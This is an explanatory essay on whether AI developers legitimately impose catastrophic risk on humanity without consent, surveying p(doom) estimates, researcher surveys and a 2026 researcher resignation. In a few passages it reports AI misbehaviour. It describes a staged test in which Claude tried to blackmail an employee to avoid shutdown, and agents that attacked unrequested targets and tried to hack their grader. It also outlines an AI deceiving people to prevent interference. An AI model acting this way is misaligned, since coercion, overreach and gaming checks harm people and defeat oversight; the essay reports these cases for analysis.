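# The legitimacy of AI developers imposing catastrophic risk on humanity without its consent

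## What is the charge against AI developers?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their own leaders and researchers believe the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Critics say it is illegitimate for the companies to build it anyway, because nobody with the authority to do so has given them permission to risk everyone else's lives. This charge is about who may decide to take the risk, so it could be true even if AI turns out well.

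Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a standard AI textbook, says the heads of the AI companies "are playing Russian roulette with every human being on Earth, without our permission", in remarks summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*. He also blames governments for failing to stop them. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told the news agency AFP that letting private entities play this game was "a total dereliction of duty", in a story carried by Courthouse News. Russell is fairly sympathetic to the executives. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that he believes each of them "wants to disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive.

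In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* raised the question of permission with one of those executives, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Cooper asked (Altman runs OpenAI). "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the exchange and Amodei's remark that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, which he gave as a reason for regulation. At the time, Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

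Amodei concedes less in his answer than he seems to. No one elects the head of a drug company either, but a regulator has to approve the drug before the company can sell it. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) asked the US Senate for roughly the same rule for AI. Developers would have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Critics who agree with Russell's proposal would accept a regulator's approval as permission, without an election.

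### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. A model that has learned much of the world's biology and chemistry can help someone without that knowledge do harm. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, told CBS News that the abilities needed to help make a biological weapon are usually the same ones that help make vaccines, so a developer can't just leave them out. Developers add safeguards instead. These are weakest in open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. In an interview reported in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell warned that users could strip out the safeguards and use such models to create biological weapons, and nobody can contain the software once it is released.

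Another risk is that developers lose control of an AI system. Engineers train a model by repeatedly adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers in a network until its output is good, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim at. It might aim at something slightly different from what its makers wanted, which Russell calls the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. A system intelligent enough to plan can work out that people might interfere, and can try to prevent that, for example by gathering resources or deceiving them about its intentions. It wouldn't need a robot body, because software can already send email, buy things, order synthetic DNA and hire people to run errands.

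AI models have already shown some of the behavior that could lead to a catastrophe. In a test that Anthropic staged, Claude controlled an email account at a fictional company and learned from the messages that it was about to be shut down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the test to leave Claude few options, and Anthropic says that after some changes the model no longer did it. A more worrying case came in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm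 with the same tendencies could take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. Even that disaster would fall far short of extinction, which remains an extrapolation from cases like these.

AI that speeds up AI research makes the other dangers worse by leaving less time to catch them. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, and it could lead to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks) before anyone knows how to control it.

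Several AI companies have themselves written these fears into their safety frameworks, the published rules that tie what a developer may train or release to tests and safeguards. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes two of these frameworks. Google's describes a model that acquires resources by itself and uses them to run more copies of itself, and Amazon's describes automated research that speeds up the development of weapons and hacking methods.

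### The argument in premises

Laid out in steps, the charge runs like this:

1. Frontier development carries a non-trivial chance of catastrophe.
2. The people exposed to that chance have neither agreed to it nor been able to opt out.
3. Imposing such a risk on people requires authorization.
4. No one entitled to authorize it has done so.
5. So the imposition is illegitimate.

Premise 1 requires a lower probability of catastrophe than people tend to assume. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, describes many experts as warning of a "non-trivial chance". A probability far below those some developers have named would satisfy the premise.

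Premises 2 and 4 rule out different kinds of consent. Each exposed person might have agreed individually, as a skydiver does, or a body entitled to speak for all of them might have agreed, as a legislature does when it permits a nuclear power station. The argument requires that neither happened. The point about opting out also matters. A nervous passenger can refuse to fly, but someone who never uses a chatbot is as exposed as someone who uses one all day.

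The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The word "such" in that premise has to refer to some feature of this risk, like its size, its permanence, or the number of people exposed to it, because if every risk to others needed permission, nobody could drive to work. Philosophers disagree about which feature that is.

### Legitimacy, authorization and consent

Legitimacy, in this argument, is the standing to make a decision for others, which is separate from whether the decision is prudent. Suppose a bank clerk, without asking, moves a customer's savings out of a fund that collapses a week later. The decision was wise, but the clerk had no right to make it. A town council, by contrast, acts legitimately when it debates and votes to spend the town's reserves on a stadium, even if the decision is foolish and the stadium stands empty.

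Amodei himself relies on this distinction. In November 2026, responding to a news report that some people at Anthropic thought AI might eventually take over decisions that humans now make, he said that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would be no reason to give up self-determination. He was talking about machines governing people, but the principle looks general, and anyone who holds it can't answer the charge just by showing that Anthropic decides well.

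Whether an act is morally permissible is also a separate question from whether it is legitimate. A passer-by who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat has nobody's permission and does nothing wrong, while a parliament can pass a cruel law by every proper procedure. So a developer could accept all five steps above, admit that it has no standing to build AI, and still say that building it is the lesser evil. That position is coherent, but it is harder to defend over ten years than in an emergency, because the developer has time to ask people and the passer-by does not.

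Developers could gain the standing they lack through authorization, which is permission given before the act by a person or body entitled to give it and able to withdraw it. Consulting people falls short of this. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once convened about 1,000 Americans to help revise the document that sets out Claude's values. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that the company alone decided what to do with their input, and that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Lovely (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate process would begin with "whether to build it in the first place". In his September essay, Amodei grants that society must have a say in how people use AI, but he likewise leaves open who decides about making it.

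Imposing a risk means raising the chance that someone else is harmed, whether or not harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on everyone along the road. A good outcome therefore wouldn't clear the companies of the charge, because people could be glad of the result and still object that nobody had asked for their consent.

Consent to a risk comes in three kinds, and defenders of the companies tend to switch between them. The first is actual consent, which a person gives explicitly, such as by signing a form before surgery. The second is tacit consent, which others infer from a person's conduct or silence. A poker player who hears the rules and stays at the table has tacitly accepted them. Around 300,000 businesses were using Claude by late 2025, but a firm that buys help with customer service has agreed to a price and some terms of use. It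 is a stretch to infer that the firm also accepted a chance of extinction, and even more of a stretch to infer this about people who bought nothing.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that a reasonable person would have given. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious accident victim. Applied to AI, the argument is that anyone sensible would accept some danger in exchange for cures and wealth. That may be true, but the surgeon guesses because the patient can't answer, whereas the public can be asked whether they accept the danger from AI.

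### Where the answers strike

Sceptics dispute premise 1. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that simply enlarging today's language models won't produce superintelligence, and calls the idea that models will program better versions of themselves a trope from the 1960s. The second point is in tension with what Amodei now reports from inside the industry. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. People would still be in danger, but a charge about these lesser harms would be more ordinary. If the sceptics are right about extinction and loss of control, the argument as stated fails because premise 1 is false.

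In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) raises a different objection to premise 1, or at least to the roulette image. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train their models and how societies govern them. This seems right, and Russell's revolver image is misleading on this point. But the objection is only a limited defense of the companies, because if somebody can raise or lower the danger, somebody also chooses how much danger is acceptable, and the critics object to who makes that choice.

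The appeal to inevitability is an objection to the word "imposing" in premise 3. If others would build the same thing anyway, a given developer adds little danger, and a careful one may even reduce it. On this view, the relevant measure is marginal risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if that developer takes part minus the probability if it doesn't. Amodei argues similarly that not building AI may simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. But Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes companies' incentives.

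Another objection to premise 3 appeals to shared benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and a defender of AI developers can say that a risk taken for everyone's good needs no separate permission, or that hypothetical consent is enough. But the benefits may not be widely shared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper comparing ways to organise AI development, finds "significant legitimacy problems" in corporate projects past a certain stage, partly because there is little guarantee that the benefits will reach people broadly.

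One could dispute premise 4 by arguing that governments have in effect agreed, since they know what the companies are doing and let it continue. Whether that amounts to permission depends on whether silence can authorize anything, and on whom a government speaks for. The same 2025 paper raises the question of legitimacy for national projects too, since one country would then be making decisions for all of humanity. According to the paper, a project that several democratically accountable governments run together would have fewer problems.

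The final defense is self-governance, which relies on good conduct in place of permission. Amodei's September plan commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Measures like this may well lower the probability in premise 1. They don't affect premise 4, because a company can't be the outside party that authorizes its own actions. Karpf also objects that Amodei is proposing to set the pace of AI development while running the company that is currently ahead.

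(One can also just deny premise 3. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, presents Amodei as arguing that voters shouldn't decide AI's future, and that it is all right that no one elected him.)

### Torres's version

The philosopher Émile Torres needs fewer outside premises to make the charge, because he holds the companies to their own words. His 2026 Truthdig essay, *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, collects their leaders' statements about democracy. Amodei wants to arm democracies with AI and foresees "a renaissance of liberal democracy". Altman says that AI companies have to work within the democratic process. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He reasoned, sensibly, that if he were on the outside, he would want to know why these people got to decide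 what happened to him.

No such board exists. By Torres's count, OpenAI's directors are Altman and a few people mostly from business, plus a retired general and a computer scientist. Torres concludes that Altman was lying. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that OpenAI did not carry out the plan, but that is enough for the argument, because Altman saw in 2016 that outsiders would have a fair complaint, named a remedy, and went ahead without it. Torres's sharpest point is that the leaders promise democracy will flourish once superintelligence arrives but don't let the public decide whether it should arrive, which Torres calls tyranny.

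Some of the supporting material is weaker. Torres is confident that voters would end the enterprise, and cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, while 10% felt more excited than concerned. That counts against the claim that the public has tacitly consented, at least in the United States, but it doesn't show how people would vote on a ban. Torres also attributes the companies' conduct to a dream of uploading minds and colonising space. The charge doesn't depend on this, because even an executive with the kindest motives would need permission.

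To show how odd the situation is, Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto whose chief executive announces a new compound that might explode spontaneously and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would surely step in. The comparison is effective partly because it leaves out the AI companies' best replies, which are that rivals are racing to build the same technology and that it could cure cancer. Torres also states Amodei's estimate more strongly than Amodei did, writing that Amodei sees a 25% chance that his technology "might kill everyone". Amodei gave 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes less severe than everyone's death.

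## What probabilities of catastrophe have developers stated, and what do the numbers mean?

Other writers besides Torres have made an executive's estimate sound more definite than it was. People in the industry call such an estimate a p(doom), meaning a person's own probability that AI leads to catastrophe. They often give the number without defining doom or saying when it would come, and its meaning tends to shift as other people repeat it.

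### The statements and where they come from

Amodei's 25% dates from a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, where an interviewer asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those figures leave no chance of an outcome in between, so he was probably describing a rough balance of hope and fear rather than forecasting a particular event. He was about as vague in July 2023, when he told Fortune (2023) that the risk of things going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his most serious wording, a 10–25% chance that something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

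At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. He was raising billions of dollars for his own AI company, xAI, at the time. In July 2026, the editor of *The Economist* interviewed him, and the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), shows that the editor cited the figure and brought up killer robots. Musk answered only that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, nevertheless presents the figure as Musk's new assessment of the chance that robots annihilate humanity.

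Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he wrote on X in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. He said that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) prints the post. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he also called the risk from existing models "low". He is worried about later models that improve themselves.

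Altman doesn't seem to have given a probability. His best-known line, that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", comes from a blog post he wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the same post, in which he imagined an AI that doesn't care about people either way and "wipes us out" while pursuing some other goal. In September 2026 he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

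That same month Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the nonprofit that controls it. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die". In a footnote, he puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He describes these numbers as subjective beliefs and doesn't claim to have a model that produces them.

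Journalists often list outsiders' figures next to the developers'. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, puts the risk of extinction at 10–20% in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists his estimate as 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of today's methods, to 99.9% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

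| Date and setting | Speaker and role at the time | Figure | Outcome meant | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, blog post | Sam Altman, not yet at OpenAI | None | Threat to humanity's "continued existence" | None |
| July 2023, Fortune interview | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–20% | "This will go wrong" | None |
| Oct. 2024, Riyadh summit | Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
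| 2025, podcast | Sundar Pichai, head of Google | None ("pretty high") | Undefined | None |
| Sept. 2025, Axios conference | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| July 2026, *Economist* interview | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX | None ("not zero") | Risk from AI and robots | None |
| Sept. 2026, Axios interview | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | None | "Sobering" new models | Next generation of models |
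| Sept. 2026, post on X | Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Sept. 2026, online statement | Paul Christiano, new board member of OpenAI's nonprofit | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years |
| Sept. 2026, same statement | Paul Christiano | None ("I expect") | Permanent loss of control, if superintelligence comes without better alignment | None |
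| 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, academic (**not a developer**) | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Cited Sept. 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, formerly at Google (**not a developer**) | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the leaders of rival companies, among them Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others. The statement does not say how likely extinction is or when it might happen.

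Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the same day as the statement. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They guessed that most signatories thought the danger was some way off and would require another scientific advance. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it doesn't fit someone who gives a 4% chance of losing control within a year.

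### Why nobody can average the figures

The outcomes in the table are too different to compare directly. Someone could, without contradiction, give a 25% chance to things going really badly and a 2% chance to extinction, since a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war would also count as going really badly.

The estimates also cover different periods, where they specify one. Christiano puts the risk at 4% in the first year and 15% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk must be about 6% in each of the next two years, so he apparently expects the danger to grow. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century would be much less alarming than Hubinger's 10%.

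Some forecasts are also conditional. Christiano says he expects humanity to lose control if someone builds superintelligence without better alignment. His 15% figure already accounts for the chance that nobody builds it within three years, or that alignment improves first. Multiplying a conditional figure by the probability of its condition gives the overall figure. For example, someone who sees a 20% chance that a company builds superintelligence this decade, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if one does, should put the risk from superintelligence this decade at 10%.

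In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The highest of these estimates is 125 times the lowest, though they come from the same panel and differ only in deadline and scenario.

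### What AI researchers say

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey of the wider field. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those invited. Each received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people.

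| What the question asked | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% |
| Probability that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% |
| Probability that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| Probability that the long-run effect of such AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% |

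The median answer was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general, although the first can't be more likely than the second, which includes it. The gap is smaller than it looks, because people answer in round numbers. Of those asked the general question, 47% gave at least 10%, against 51% of those asked about control, and that small difference moved the median from 5% to 10%. The mean answer to the general question was higher than the median, at 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers.

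Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has a good answer in its *FAQ*: the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but has not published the results, so the published answers predate most of the progress that alarmed Hubinger and Christiano.

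A larger survey seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysed responses come to about 4% of the people invited.

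The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Their result is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

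### How far to trust a p(doom)

An insurer can work out the chance that a house burns down by counting fires in thousands of similar houses. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly he believes it will happen. Roughly, someone who gives an event a 10% probability should consider a bet on it fair at odds of nine to one against.

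Subjective probabilities can still be good or bad. The usual test is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the things a person calls 10% likely should happen. Weather forecasters can check this every day. No one has a track record on human extinction, because it has never happened and no one would survive to check the forecasts if it did. A good outcome won't settle much either. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that won't prove Hubinger wrong, since he gave that outcome a chance of up to 90%.

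The next best evidence is a forecaster's record on related questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Anyone can check a forecast like that against what happens. Someone who is right about the speed of progress could still be wrong about the danger, but the two are connected, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks fast progress makes a catastrophe about five times likelier. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved fairly soon, and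 it isn't clear how well that skill carries over to longer-range ones.

The answers may also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than other people's. AI Impacts replies that this result has been found only once, and that a researcher who believed the risk was minuscule would have entered 0% or 1% rather than 5%. So people who give the usual answers probably don't mean one in a million, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

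Debate doesn't bring people much closer either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried forecasters began about 20 percentage points apart on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and barely moved after debating each other. Where estimates do agree, the agreement may be weak evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that 241 AI models gave a median estimate of 10%, with far less spread than human experts. The models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are probably closer to a single estimate than to 241 independent ones.

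Sceptics therefore have a strong case against the precision of these numbers. Hinton himself says that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). LeCun agrees, but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many researchers seem to share some of his scepticism. Of the 671 whom Grace and colleagues asked, 55% thought people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

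LeCun's two points conflict, however, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody knows that it is under 0.01%. A wild guess of 10% might be far too high, or too low. To reject the charge's first premise, that the chance of catastrophe is non-trivial, a sceptic needs positive reasons to think the chance is tiny, such as Newport's argument that enlarging language models won't lead to superintelligence.

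### How low would be low enough?

If the sceptics are right and the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a million, the expected death toll (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability) is still 8,000, since there are about 8 billion people. At LeCun's ceiling of 0.01% it is 800,000, and at the surveyed researchers' 5% it would be 400 million, if all of that 5% were extinction. The expected toll would be below one death only if the probability were less than one in 8 billion.

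This arithmetic shows that a small probability isn't automatically trivial when everyone is exposed. The figure of 8,000 deaths is an average over a million cases, in one of which everyone dies and in the rest of which nobody does. It leaves out the people who would never be born, and any future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

The arithmetic also can't show whether taking the risk is wise, because it counts only harms. A medical advance that saved 100,000 lives would easily outweigh an expected 8,000 deaths. And it can't show whether the risk is legitimate. Each person's chance of dying would be one in a million, and people impose risks of about that size on one another all the time without asking. It is a moral question whether an act that imposes such a risk on 8 billion people at once needs permission when imposing it on one person doesn't.

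## Does stating the risk openly reduce a developer's responsibility or increase it?

Hubinger posted his estimate on 8 September 2026 in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had announced on X that evening that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 or so, but that many executives tone this down for the press.

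Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes the researcher, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's staff haven't taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have, but think they must get there first because no rival will be as responsible. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) quotes his complaint about authorization, that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office chat program).

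Staff had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time colleagues who were staying agreed in public. Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct" and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

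paddo reports that Anthropic told CBS it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI declined to comment. On 13 September Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei had written the day before that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

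Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. A very similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the attention to timing, because most Americans had turned against new data centres earlier that year. He also warns that people repeat a claim because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true. So the size of the audience is no evidence that Coxon is right. His colleagues' agreement is better evidence, though mainly of what people inside the company believe.

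### Why admitting the risk looks worse

The replies angered Newport more than the resignation did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that Anthropic's staff had described their product as a weapon of mass destruction that they probably can't keep from going off by accident, and had shown no interest in stopping. "And now they're bragging about it," he adds. An article in the magazine Current Affairs states its conclusion in its title, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

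The anger has a sound basis, because knowing about a risk makes someone more responsible for taking it. If a landlord has no reason to suspect that a heater leaks carbon monoxide and a tenant dies, the death is an accident. A landlord who thinks there is a 10% chance of a leak and leaves the heater on has knowingly risked the tenant's life, which is close to what lawyers call recklessness. Like that landlord, Hubinger's colleagues can't plead ignorance.

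A developer is to blame for taking a risk because of what it believed about the danger, whether or not it told anyone. Suppose two companies build the same model with the same safeguards, and the head of each puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%. One publishes the figure and the other keeps it to herself. Both knowingly took the same risk, but the second acted worse because she also hid something that the people in danger would want to know. Yet the public will be angrier with the first, because nobody can prove what the second believed.

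Publishing the estimate therefore gives critics evidence of the developer's responsibility but does not increase it. Critics who treat the admission itself as the offence give other executives a reason to keep quiet, and if Coxon is right, many already do.

A third company might decline to estimate the risk at all. Responsibility can't depend only on what a company believes, because then declining would be the safest way to avoid blame. People who run a dangerous operation have a duty to find out how dangerous it is, so ignorance excuses them only if they had no reason to look. Frontier developers have plenty of reason to look after years of warnings from their own field.

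Newport's own position is slightly awkward here. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, so he thinks the companies are wrong about the danger they confess to. Someone who fires into a crowd with a gun that turns out to be unloaded has shown what he is willing to do, but nobody was going to be shot. If Newport is right, the admission tells us a good deal about the companies' character and little about the danger of extinction. (He does expect agents with hacking tools to do serious harm short of that, and thinks the companies could stop building the most dangerous kind at almost no cost to their revenue.)

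*Current Affairs* also claims more than the landlord example supports. Believing that a product could kill everyone is a very strong reason not to make it, but Amodei thinks that holding back could make catastrophe more likely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that he told CNN the wrong people will end up controlling the technology if Anthropic moves too slowly (*因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic*, 2026). If that were true, building could be the lesser evil even at 15%. But being honest about the 15% doesn't show that the claim is true, so it needs a separate defence.

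### A duty to warn and a duty to stop

Whether a warning is enough depends mostly on what the people who hear it can do. A forester who shouts before felling a tree has done enough if everyone nearby can step aside. But if a hiker with a broken leg is lying in the tree's path, the forester has a duty to stop cutting, and shouting a warning doesn't fulfill it.

A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation carries a 15% chance of death shifts much of the responsibility for the decision to her. She understands the danger, can weigh it against her illness, and can prevent the operation by refusing it. The life at stake is also her own. The public can understand an AI developer's warning too, at least roughly, but no member of the public can refuse the risk. Newport supports a call to boycott OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products. A boycott might well put pressure on the companies, but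 the people taking part would still be in danger.

The public as a whole can do more through its lawmakers, which is the best argument for candour. When Sanders announced his bill, he pointed out that AI's own builders concede it could endanger humanity's future, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He could hardly have said this if the researchers had kept quiet.

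Lawmakers who learn of a risk can become responsible for it without the developer becoming any less responsible. If a factory owner tells the town council that a chemical tank may burst, and the council does nothing, the council is also to blame. But the owner is no less to blame than before, because the owner can still empty the tank.

Lawmakers also need time, because passing a law can take years, and Christiano puts the chance of permanently losing control within one year at 4%. A developer that says society should decide, while training its next model as fast as it can, uses up the time society has to decide. If a company issues a warning in order to leave the decision to society, it has to avoid settling the matter itself before anyone answers. Amodei's plan to slow down partly achieves this, and Coxon's temporary ban would go further.

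### The suspicion that doom sells

Many people don't take the warnings at face value. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the warnings became urgent again just as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. In June, Fortune (2026) had reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public. Warning that a product might take over the world makes it sound valuable, and strict regulation could also shut out smaller rivals.

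The claim that these warnings are marketing is a weak account of what the speakers believe. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* reports that Altman told a conference in 2015, when he had little to sell, that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" before then. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with everyone's lives is unlikely to raise its share price. A marketing department would not have written Hubinger's sentence about having no plan. Executives may still profit from these fears, even if they sincerely hold them.

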